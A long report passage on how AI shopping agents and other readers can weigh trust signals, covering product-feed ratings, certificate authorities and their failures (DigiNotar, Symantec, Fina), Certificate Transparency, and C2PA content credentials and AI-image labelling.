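The differences between types of site suggest that an agent should not treat schema markup as a mark of quality. Journals had it about half as often as commercial sites. The gap was wider for a visible statement that a medical professional had reviewed the page, which appeared on 71.1 per cent of commercial pages and 11.4 per cent of journal pages, even though the journals are peer-reviewed. An agent that awarded points for self-declared signals would rank the commercial sites above the journals.

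### Product feeds for shopping agents

A shop that wants to sell through an AI assistant can send its catalogue directly instead of relying on its web pages. OpenAI documents a product feed alongside its Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases through an AI agent. In OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, each row describes one item, and the merchant may include a star rating from 0 to 5 and a review count. OpenAI asks merchants to base both figures on the same set of reviews and to omit the rating if there are no reviews.

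These rules cover format and consistency, and the schema has no test of whether a rating is true. OpenAI says it may not reject every badly formatted value at upload. A barcode number in the same feed must end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, which exposes most typing errors. A rating has no such check, and the feed does not accept the individual reviews behind it, so an agent with only the feed cannot look for duplicate reviews. Ratings of the store, rather than its products, need a separate arrangement with OpenAI.

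Google's counterpart is the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify, Walmart, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies. Merchants who adopt it can offer a checkout button in Gemini and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The tools for setting it up in Google's Merchant Center are still open only to pilot merchants in the United States, according to Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center*. When an agent requests a product, the merchant's server returns its details, which may include a rating. In the protocol's *Catalog Capability*, a rating consists of an average, a scale and an optional number of reviews, with no field for who collected the reviews.

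Under the protocol, an AI platform can send the merchant data to help detect abuse, such as the buyer's internet address, but these values must not be the buyer's own claims. No equivalent rule prevents the rating from being the seller's own claim.

OpenAI and Google may well run checks that they do not publish. A feed also has an advantage over markup on an anonymous website, because the merchant has enrolled and could lose access if caught lying. But an agent that sees only the number has no more reason to believe it than if it were in the shop's own code. An extra field would help if it named whoever collected the reviews and gave an address where the agent could look up the average. The agent could then check with the collector instead of the seller, as it already can with a platform's badge.

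## Delegated trust: certificate authorities

Unlike a rating in a product feed, a website certificate comes from an outside party that has checked the claim. Software that relies on certificates has to trust certificate authorities (CAs), including ones the charger shop has never dealt with. With few exceptions, any CA on a browser's trust list can sign a certificate for any domain. Even if the shop uses a careful CA, a careless one can give a stranger a certificate in the shop's name, and browsers will accept it.

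A browser is therefore no safer than the weakest CA on its list, and usually less safe, because each CA adds risk. Suppose each CA has a 1 per cent chance of giving an attacker a false certificate in any year. If CAs fail independently, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. With a hundred CAs it is about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, but a hundred CAs is realistic, since Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate policy, counted well over a hundred from dozens of countries on Microsoft's list.

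A false certificate helps only an attacker who can also get between the reader and the real site, for example by running a public Wi-Fi network or controlling a country's internet connections. Domain owners can publish a record naming the CAs that may issue certificates for their domain. CAs check this record before they sign, but browsers ignore it. The record can therefore prevent an honest CA's mistake but does nothing against a hacked CA.

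### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA with about 50 employees. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of a break-in there. The intruders left traces from 17 June to 22 July 2011. DigiNotar kept its signing servers in a physically secure room, but computers on its management network could reach them. All the servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single user name and a weak password gave access to all of them. The intruders made 531 fraudulent certificates, for names including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

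A routine check at DigiNotar found 128 fraudulent certificates on 19 July. By 27 July the company had revoked 332, but it had not told any browser maker. It missed a certificate, created on 10 July, that covered every google.com subdomain. Browsers of the time checked with the issuing CA that a certificate was still valid, so DigiNotar's logs recorded requests about the Google certificate. These rose quickly from 4 August and came from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 per cent of them in Iran. Whoever was intercepting the connections could have read those people's Gmail and copied the cookies that kept them logged in.

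A user in Iran raised the alarm in a Google forum after Chrome warned about the certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Other browsers had no such list, and Chrome had none for most other sites.

A status check with DigiNotar would not have exposed the false certificate. DigiNotar had no record of it, and its status server followed the normal practice of returning "good" for any serial number not marked as revoked, including unknown ones. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, the day the case became public, and on 1 September the server began returning "revoked" for unknown serial numbers.

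That same week Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, permanently removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted CAs. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had kept the breach quiet for six weeks, although some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site; nobody knew how many false certificates existed; and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year Comodo, another CA, had reported a similar breach immediately, and it stayed on the list. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued under a government scheme, but it stopped trusting those too after the government audited the company and withdrew its assurance. DigiNotar went bankrupt before the end of September.

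### How Certificate Transparency works

The DigiNotar case led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that CAs issue. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains the system in the course of an incident report. Cloudflare runs internet infrastructure, including some of the logs. A certificate normally passes through these steps:

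1. The CA checks the applicant and prepares a precertificate, a draft that browsers will not accept.
2. The CA sends the draft to several logs, which independent organisations run.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a set period, usually a day.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
5. The browser checks the chain of signatures as before, and many browsers also demand timestamps from at least two logs.
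6. Domain owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates they did not order.

A log's operator could still cheat by quietly deleting an entry, so the logs store certificates in a structure called a Merkle tree. In a log with four certificates, the software hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a single number, the root. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing or removing any certificate changes the root, so anyone who kept the old one can notice. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only the fourth certificate's hash and the combined hash of the first two. Anyone with the third certificate can then recompute the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs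 about 30 hashes.

A CA can still sign a false certificate, but the logs make it hard to use one in a browser without leaving public evidence. Someone still has to look for that evidence. Programs other than browsers often do not check the timestamps. Cloudflare says that most software for looking up internet addresses does not require them, and neither do the common code libraries that programs use to fetch web pages. An AI agent that fetches the charger shop's page with such a library may accept a certificate that Chrome would refuse.

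### Symantec, Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

In September 2015, Google's monitoring of the logs revealed that Thawte, one of Symantec's brands, had issued a certificate for google.com that Google never requested. Symantec said it was an internal test and at first reported 23 such certificates. Under pressure, it then found 164 more for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch in the logs. Two months later, Google said its inquiry had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years through partners that Symantec had not properly supervised. Symantec called this exaggerated. It was then the third-largest CA, with about 17 per cent of the market, and it sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year.

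Entrust, a long-established CA, lost Chrome's trust over rule violations that had no known victims. In March 2024 it disclosed that more than 26,000 of its extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies. It resisted revoking them within the five days allowed by industry rules, arguing that the flaw was harmless. Outsiders on Mozilla's public incident tracker pressed the company and pointed to earlier promises it had broken. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of such failures.

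A year later, Google also withdrew trust from Chunghwa Telecom, in Taiwan, and Netlock, in Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) describes repeated compliance failures and broken commitments to improve, which Google's staff found in the incident reports that CAs must publish. No single incident prompted the decision. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) argues that this is typical, and that CAs get into trouble when they blame a missed review or a software bug without asking why it happened.

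| CA | Made public | Browser stopped accepting new certificates | Time between | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 29 August 2011 | By 2 September 2011 (Firefox) | Under a week | Rejected at once, except the Dutch government's, which followed within days |
| Symantec | March 2017 | December 2017 (Chrome) | About 8 months | Rejected in two stages, ending in October 2018 |
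| Entrust | June 2024 | November 2024 (Chrome) | About 4½ months | Accepted until expiry |
| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 (Chrome) | 2 months | Accepted until expiry |

Certificate Transparency made the gentler treatment in the last two rows possible. Chrome checks the log's signed timestamp and rejects certificates logged after the cut-off, so a CA cannot get round it by backdating. Windows has been slower. Microsoft (2025) set its cut-off for Entrust at 16 April 2025, five months after Chrome's, and Microsoft's *February 2024 Deployment Notice* (2024) shows it was still disabling an old Symantec root more than five years after Chrome had finished.

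### Fina and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to translate names such as example.com into numerical internet addresses. Anyone who could impersonate the service could send those devices to the wrong sites. Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, Fina, Croatia's state financial agency and a CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare. The certificates also listed unregistered names such as test1.hr, and some named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.".

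Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina revoked five of the twelve certificates within 33 minutes of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for 9 to 102 days. Fina revoked three of them within five minutes on 6 November 2024, which suggests a deliberate cleanup, but it issued another four months later.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs, where any monitor could have found them. Cloudflare missed them even though it offers its customers a service that watches the logs. Cloudflare said that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It also said that it received too many alerts to review by hand, so it had not switched them on for all its domains.

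The certificates had been publicly visible for eighteen months when a Hacker News post raised the matter on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports through its channel for security flaws, but staff misfiled both. On 3 September, Zhang (2025) posted *Incident Report* to Mozilla's public mailing list, where Cloudflare's team saw it. Cloudflare alerted Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 UTC. Microsoft was blocking the certificates by 21:27, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

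Microsoft's trust list included Fina. The other three big lists, run by Google, Apple and Mozilla, never had, so the risk fell on users of Edge and other Windows programs that rely on Microsoft's list. An attacker would have needed both one of the private keys and control of a victim's route to 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare found no sign of an attack, but says it could not detect one carried out on a user's own network. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys never left its systems and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare cannot verify this. According to Cyber Security News, Microsoft did not say why the certificates had gone unnoticed.

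Fina's account, Perincic's *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, lists thirteen certificates because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. Staff had been testing the live system and typed in the wrong addresses. Fina's published rules had allowed test certificates from that system since June 2019. Its internal checks missed the problem because they sampled only customers' certificates, and the yearly outside audits missed it too. Fina also had no linting software, which checks a certificate for errors before the CA signs it, until December 2025. Readers of Mozilla's list found more faulty certificates from Fina within a day or two, some for private network addresses that nobody can prove they control and others for domain names containing spaces. Fina hired a new auditor, received the auditor's report in February 2026 and declared its planned repairs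 complete.

The Fina case is misissuance, apparently with no dishonest intent.

### Shorter lifetimes

Each of Fina's certificates was valid for a year. The CA/Browser Forum's limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and to 47 in March 2029. Under a 47-day limit, the certificate that Fina issued in May 2025 would have expired on 10 July, and the one that it issued on 18 July and left unrevoked would have expired on 3 September, the day of Zhang's report. Only the August certificate would still have been valid after that. Unmitigated Risk argues that certificates for numerical addresses should have even shorter lifetimes, as Let's Encrypt's already do, at about six days.

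Expiry also ends trust in certificates that a CA fails to revoke. In May 2025 Microsoft, which runs a CA as well as a trust list, reported that a copying error had put a false statement about its certificates into its policy document. Under the industry's rules, Microsoft had five days to revoke every certificate issued while that document was in force, and about 75 million of them were still valid. Revoking them together would have expanded its revocation lists to more than 600 megabytes, too large for many programs to load. Microsoft instead planned to revoke them in weekly batches until mid-November and expected many to expire before it reached them. With a 47-day limit, all of them would have expired by 7 June without being revoked. But short lifetimes mean that websites need software to renew their certificates, since few owners will do it by hand eight times a year.

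Signatures also weaken as computers and methods for breaking them improve, so readers need a way to retire old keys and algorithms. In February 2020 researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number, which would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Website certificates require at least 2,048 bits, which is far harder, but a large enough quantum computer could break RSA keys of that size too. The American standards agency NIST therefore published three standards in August 2024 for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, two of them for signatures. Website certificates expire, so they can move to a new algorithm within months. Roots change more slowly, and Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* ends website trust in any root whose key is more than 15 years old. Let's Encrypt's Root X1, from 2015, would reach that age in 2030. Changing signatures can also break the software that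 checks them, and Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) warns that some applications may fail even when Windows considers the new signature valid.

### Chrome's 2026 rule for roots

Many CAs have used one root for several jobs, such as websites, staff smart cards and document time-stamping. Replacing that root disrupts all of them, which makes both the CA and the browser maker slower to act. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required every root on Chrome's list to serve only website certificates.

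The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional acknowledged the coming requirement in March 2025 and again in February 2026, but missed the deadline (clopez, 2026, *Firmaprofesional*). Seven certificates under its root, for uses such as smart-card logon and time-stamping, broke the new rule. Google told the company on 10 July 2026 that Chrome would reject website certificates logged after 30 September. Firmaprofesional did not ask for an exemption. It moved its website customers to certificates from DigiCert and decided to leave the browsers' lists. It also declined to revoke the seven certificates straight away, because that would have interrupted services unrelated to websites. A critic on Mozilla's tracker objected that a CA could now let a known violation run until its removal date.

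Microsoft plans similar changes. *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) describes plans for separate roots for websites, email and software, a ten-year limit on new roots and compulsory public incident reports. A Microsoft list of approved transparency logs was still planned for the future.

### Why browsers can correct CAs

Browser makers have been able to discipline CAs because four conditions have held, at least in part. A few powerful browser makers decide which CAs to trust, public logs show which certificates CAs have signed, browser makers can credibly threaten to exclude a CA, and they do not depend on CAs for money.

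Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft maintain the lists that most browsers use, and a CA that Chrome rejects can sell few certificates. Individual shoppers could not have coordinated against Symantec as the browser makers did. But the lists protect people only if the one on their own device is strict. Microsoft's list included Fina, which had about 201 unexpired certificates, and Unmitigated Risk doubts that Fina could meet Microsoft's requirement that a CA offer "broad value" to Windows customers. Microsoft can block individual certificates within hours, as it did with Fina's, but it schedules the CA removals it initiates only for February and August. Governments can also make the lists less strict. The Dutch exemption for DigiNotar lasted a few days, but new EU identity rules require browsers to recognise certificates from CAs that member states approve, and Fina is on the EU's list. In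 2025, browser makers were negotiating to keep this recognition separate from ordinary website trust.

The logs exposed misissuance by Symantec and, belatedly, Fina. They are less useful against the kind of failure that led to the distrust of Entrust and Chunghwa Telecom, because they don't show whether a CA has kept its commitments. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, listed 75 CA incidents, including 17 cases of misissuance, 19 audit findings and 14 failures to disclose something properly or on time. Much of what browser makers know about CAs therefore comes from audits and from the CAs' own reports, which CAs publish because browsers may stop trusting them if they stay silent.

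The threat of exclusion weakens as a CA grows. Removing Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock took two months, while phasing out Symantec's certificates took nineteen. Even an uncontested planned retirement can be slow. DigiCert began issuing from replacements for one of its old roots in 2020 and announced the change in 2023, but browsers didn't drop the root until April 2026, according to Cloudflare. In September 2025 Let's Encrypt accounted for 46.5 per cent of unexpired certificates and DigiCert for 22.2 per cent. Dropping either overnight would break a large part of the web, and users would probably blame the browser. Each removal also makes the next one harder, since the customers usually move to a bigger CA. Symantec's and Firmaprofesional's customers went to DigiCert, and Sectigo bought Entrust's website certificate business. When Microsoft's CA failed to revoke its 75 million certificates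 on time, a participant on Mozilla's tracker pointed out that Entrust's removal had begun similarly. Four months later Microsoft's CA still accounted for 3.45 per cent of unexpired certificates.

CAs do not pay browser makers for a place on their lists, so browser makers lose no fees when they remove one, but they can have other interests in the decision. Google runs both Chrome and a CA that accounted for 8.9 per cent of unexpired certificates, and it could gain customers whenever Chrome excludes a competitor. The record does not suggest that this has driven its decisions. Mozilla and Microsoft also acted against Entrust, and the complaints about Entrust were public. It would be harder for browser makers to be impartial if Google's own CA misbehaved. Google would be judging itself, and Mozilla would have to consider that removing the CA might stop Firefox from opening many of the sites its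 users visit. Mozilla has also long drawn most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

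## Provenance: what a valid content credential shows

A content credential uses the same kind of certificate as a website, but to identify whoever signed a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the format. A file's provenance is which device or program made it and what people did to it afterwards. A browser checks a website's certificate again on each visit, and a certificate authority can replace a faulty one within days. Signing mistakes are much harder to take back, because a photo may circulate for decades after a camera signs it, often through apps that ignore credentials.

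### Signing and checking a photo

C2PA (2025) divides a credential, also called a manifest, into assertions, a claim and a signature. When the charger seller exports the product photo, the editing program goes through these steps:

1. It writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard kinds and signers may add their own, but every credential needs a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a binding.
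2. To make the binding, it computes a hash of the photo and records the hash as an assertion.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a single record called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with the software maker's private key and adds the maker's certificate.
5. If it is online, it can ask a time-stamp authority, an outside service, to confirm with its own signature that the credential existed at that moment.
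6. It saves the result inside the photo file, or separately if the format has no room for it.

A validator, the program that checks credentials, then compares the hashes. If someone has changed a pixel, the photo no longer matches the binding. If someone has changed "edited" to "created", the assertion no longer matches the claim, and anyone who also altered the claim would need the private key to re-sign it. An intact credential counts as trusted only if its signer's certificate also traces back to a CA on C2PA's trust list.

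C2PA's specification has provided for a trust list since January 2024, but the coalition kept only an unofficial one until it opened a conformance programme in June 2025. To join the programme, certificate authorities (CAs) must meet a certificate policy, and makers of cameras, editing programs and validators must sign an agreement and supply evidence that they follow the rules. C2PA publishes a list of qualifying products, and CAs record each signing product's security level in its certificate. C2PA froze the unofficial list on 1 January 2026, but content signed under it while the signing certificate was current still counts as valid under the older rules.

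The hash that binds a credential to a file can't cover the whole file, because a file can't contain a hash of itself. The program that creates the credential therefore skips the credential's own bytes, and the format allows it to skip others. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro left a photo's location in the skipped part. When they changed the location, a validator from C2PA's approved list displayed the false one without a warning.

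### What the reader learns from a valid credential

A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key made the statements it contains about a file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature covers. It doesn't prove that the statements are true, and C2PA says so plainly.

A company that makes a device or a program usually holds the key. Since the 2024 version of the specification, the signer has been the software or hardware that creates the credential. A photographer's name is optional, and C2PA leaves the method of checking it to other standards. If the charger seller made the picture in a program that adds no credentials and then cropped it in one that does, the credential might record only the crop. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that cryptography cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

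Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show whether the scene was real. C2PA gives the example of a person who photographs a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, and viewers mistake the photo for one of a real event. Sony, which sells cameras that sign their photos, advertises a check in its *Camera Authenticity Solution* that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat screen. That should catch a photo of a television, but it would pass a staged scene with real objects in it.

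A credential also belongs to a file, not to the page where the file appears. A second shop could copy the charger photo with its credential and use it to sell a different charger, and every check would still pass.

The value of a valid credential therefore depends on the signer. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about trust in content generally. A news agency that signs its own photos has a reputation to lose and knows where the photos came from, but the maker of the seller's editing program knows nothing about chargers.

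In October 2026 the British government began a trial of credentials on some of its own material. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* tells the public that credentials help people check that content comes from government and "has not been misleadingly altered". Checking that content comes from government is a good use of the technology, as long as the certificate names the government and people know which name to expect. The claim about misleading alteration is too strong, because a validator can detect changes since signing and list the edits that the signer recorded, but a person has to judge whether an edit misleads.

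### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photos. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within about a week Adam Horshack, a photographer, showed that a flaw in one of the camera's functions let it sign image data that its sensor had not captured. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. In the following weeks Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

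Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Horshack did not have to break any cryptography. The Nikon camera and its key were genuine and the signature was mathematically correct, but the camera issued a credential it should not have.

Later that month Nikon told its customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the credentials on their photos could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Photographers who had not exploited the flaw lost their proof too, presumably because Nikon could not tell which photos involved it. Cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing photos until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*.

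Nikon could not make validators check for the revocation. C2PA's software kit included code for this check, but PetaPixel reported that the available validators did not run it by default. When Horshack turned it on, the fake failed validation. Horshack then asked the developers of one common tool to make the check standard. Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, tested the pug picture in two approved validators more than six months later. Adobe's Inspect tool, which the British government suggests to the public, reported a valid signature, and Verifieddit reported an invalid one. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

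C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect privacy. When a validator asks a CA about a certificate, the CA learns that somebody is looking at a file from that signer. C2PA prefers the signer to fetch the certificate's status when signing and store it in the credential. For Horshack's pug, the stored status would have been good, because Nikon had not yet revoked the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues instead recommend revocation lists, which C2PA's rules forbid. A validator would download the whole list and look up the certificate itself, so the CA would not learn which file the validator was checking.

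A photo's history should remain verifiable after its signer's certificate expires, so C2PA lets a credential stay valid indefinitely if a time stamp shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. A CA can also limit a revocation to signatures made in a certain period. Both features depend on the time stamp, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace it without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They also show that an unchanged file can stop validating. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later.

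Google's signing has failed in a similar way. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image that validates as an unedited photo from the Pixel Camera app, which holds the conformance programme's highest security rating.

### What a missing credential means

A missing credential is stronger evidence that a file is fake when more genuine files have credentials. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 photos are genuine and 100 are fake, and that none of the fakes has a credential. If 1 per cent of the genuine photos reach the reader with a credential, 891 genuine photos and 100 fakes have none, so a photo without a credential has a 10.1 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 10 per cent for all the photos. If 90 per cent of the genuine photos had one, only 90 would lack it, and the chance would be 52.6 per cent.

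Conditions in 2026 are probably much closer to the first case. Signing is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove the credential, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing laboratory certificate is suspicious when every honest seller could show one, but honest photographers may own an older camera, have switched signing off, or have posted the photo on a site that resized it. A missing credential therefore leaves the file's origin unknown.

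A missing credential is more informative when the reader knows that the source signs everything and has downloaded the file directly from that source. If a news agency signed every photo on its website, a missing credential there would be a reason to check the photo, but one missing from a copy forwarded through a chat app would not.

Readers might also take a missing label as a sign that an image is not AI-generated, since several AI companies mark what their generators produce. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tests how well this works. In March 2026 its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The results, in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, were as follows:

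| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

In an earlier test in October 2025, Indicator found labels on 169 of 516 posts, about a third. Every platform except Instagram had improved by March. The tests measured which labels users saw. Because a platform can base a label on a credential or some other mark, the tests don't show how many platforms keep credentials intact.

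Suppose that half of the images in a feed come from these AI tools and that the platform never labels a genuine photo by mistake. An image without a label would have a 46 per cent chance of being AI-generated at Instagram's rate, and a 25 per cent chance at LinkedIn's. Both figures make the labels look more reliable than they are, because anyone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark.

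Labelling depended on the generator as well as the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body. Meta's generator writes IPTC's own tag into its files, and some of its images were labelled on Instagram, which Meta owns, but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube.

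Labels can also lead people to doubt genuine media. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For example, a politician's allies might add an AI mark to a real but embarrassing photo. The report also recommends that the industry improve how it displays results, so that people do not dismiss genuine media because it has no credential.

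Signers can make credentials easier to recover. The signer keeps a copy in an online store and hides an invisible watermark in the image, containing a number that leads to the copy. If a platform strips the credential, software can read the number and fetch the copy. NSA (2025), guidance from the American National Security Agency and partner agencies, also describes adding a fingerprint, a summary computed from the image's appearance, which software can match against the store. Fingerprints find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. Young and colleagues think that signed credentials combined with watermarks can give high confidence, but that fingerprints cannot.

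### Who can discipline the signers

Browser makers could correct certificate authorities (CAs) because a few browser makers controlled the trust lists, public logs exposed false certificates, CAs feared exclusion, and browser makers did not depend on CAs for income. C2PA concentrates control more than the web does. It keeps one trust list that every validator must recognise, so removal from it should take effect everywhere. An 11-member steering committee governs the coalition of more than 300 members.

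But the readers who would have to be strict are often signers too. Sony, which co-chairs C2PA, makes signing cameras and offers to verify their photos. OpenAI joined the steering committee in 2024, as OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* announced, and now runs a public verification tool. Other members are in a similar position:

| Member | As a signer | As a reader |
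|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Adds credentials in its editing programs | Runs the Inspect validator |
| Google | Signs Pixel photos and its AI output | Labels videos on YouTube |
| OpenAI | Marks its AI output | Runs a verification tool |
| Sony | Makes signing cameras | Verifies photos from them |
| Meta | Its AI generator seems to add no credentials | Labels images on Instagram |

A company that votes for stricter signing rules will therefore often have to change its own products. Members also seem free to ignore the standard, since Indicator found the gap in Meta's generator even though Meta sits on the steering committee.

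C2PA also has less public evidence to work from. It publishes the names of approved products and CAs, but its 2025 account of the system includes no public log of signing certificates like the one for websites. Such a log might also help people link photos to a particular camera. Horshack and Buchanan exposed the flaws in Nikon's and Google's signing by making forgeries and publishing them. A forger who kept quiet would have left no trace in a log.

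The conformance programme could make up for some of this if its checks were strict. Golaszewski and colleagues say that it certifies products without technical review. Approval rests largely on companies' own reports, and the programme sets no security requirements for validators. Young and colleagues say that the programme now defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. The two accounts partly concern different products, because the security levels apply to those that sign and not to those that check. Golaszewski and colleagues also studied an early version of the programme, while Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, published Young and colleagues' report. Buchanan's forgery still supports the critics, since the app it imitated had the top rating.

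C2PA responds to criticism, but slowly. Version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, includes some of the changes that Golaszewski and colleagues had suggested, as does Google's Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the remaining suggestions. In 2025, C2PA wrote that it had not requested any independent reviews of its specifications, but it pointed to two published by government agencies.

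Apple has built its own system outside C2PA. Reference Image, a camera mode announced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, signs the raw data in the sensor before other parts of the phone can change it. According to Gregory's *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), if the owner wants a version to share, Apple's servers check that the sensor and the phone belong together, process the picture as little as possible and sign it with Apple's own key. Apple also looks for signs of fraud in the raw data and can revoke all the images from a suspect sensor. Gregory, who has worked on C2PA's analysis of possible harms and whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls it the most reliable approach yet to showing that a photo is real, but notes that Apple's technical paper does not say whether the fraud check looks for photos of screens. Developers raised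 the same objection, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

Apple can probably act faster than C2PA because it makes the camera, issues the certificates and decides what to revoke. That control also means nobody outside the company can exclude it if it makes a mistake or protects a product. Every Reference Image has the same Apple signature, so the signature does not identify the photographer. This anonymity depends on Apple's servers working as Apple describes.

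### Privacy and exclusion

The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that a credential recording who took a photo, and where and when, can endanger the photographer. It also objects that users can remove only some kinds of statement, such as a location, and that removed information may still be accessible elsewhere. C2PA wants creators to choose whether to take part, but companies that build products on the standard may override that choice. The report also warns that a missing credential can lower a file's standing, which hurts people who stay out for good reasons.

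C2PA answers that people may use a pseudonym or remain anonymous, and that users can remove sensitive statements. These protections are real, but the coalition does not guarantee that personal information stays confidential. In its own analysis of harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, the coalition accepts that governments could misuse the system and that tools built on it "may result in human rights violations". The two sides agree on much of the risk but differ on whether guidance to the companies that build products will limit it.

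A credential can also put viewers at risk. It can point to data on a remote server, and whoever runs the server can log the IP address of each viewer whose software fetches that data. C2PA notes that this could endanger lives in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. A validator can avoid the problem by not fetching remote data.

Protecting privacy sometimes weakens security. The location in the Pixel photo was easy to falsify because the format lets signers leave such data unprotected so that users can delete it later. Golaszewski and colleagues propose extra signatures that would let users remove the location but prevent anyone from replacing it.

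As more people use credentials, those without them are put at a greater disadvantage. In the example of 1,000 photos, a person without a credential hardly suffers when 1 per cent of genuine photos have one. When 90 per cent do, a reader using these figures would think a photo without one more likely fake than not. The 90 honest people whose photos would be misjudged might include activists who removed their credentials for safety and people who can't afford a new phone.

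### Adoption and the law in late 2026

Tools that attach content credentials are spreading faster than tools that read them. Leica released the first consumer camera with credentials in October 2023, and Nikon, Sony and Google have since added them to cameras or phones. Adobe's programs attach them, and Gregory lists Google, OpenAI and TikTok among the companies that use the standard. Support on platforms is patchier, as Indicator's tests showed, and the British government is trialling credentials on only some of its content.

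Two laws now push companies towards marking AI output, though neither names C2PA. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format that lets others detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give generators already on the market more time.

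California's AI Transparency Act, which the state passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, also covers what happens after an image leaves the generator. The amended Act sets three dates:

- From 2 August 2026, companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. It has to give the company's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free tool that detects it.
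- From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it.
- Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must give users the option of a hidden disclosure in what they capture.

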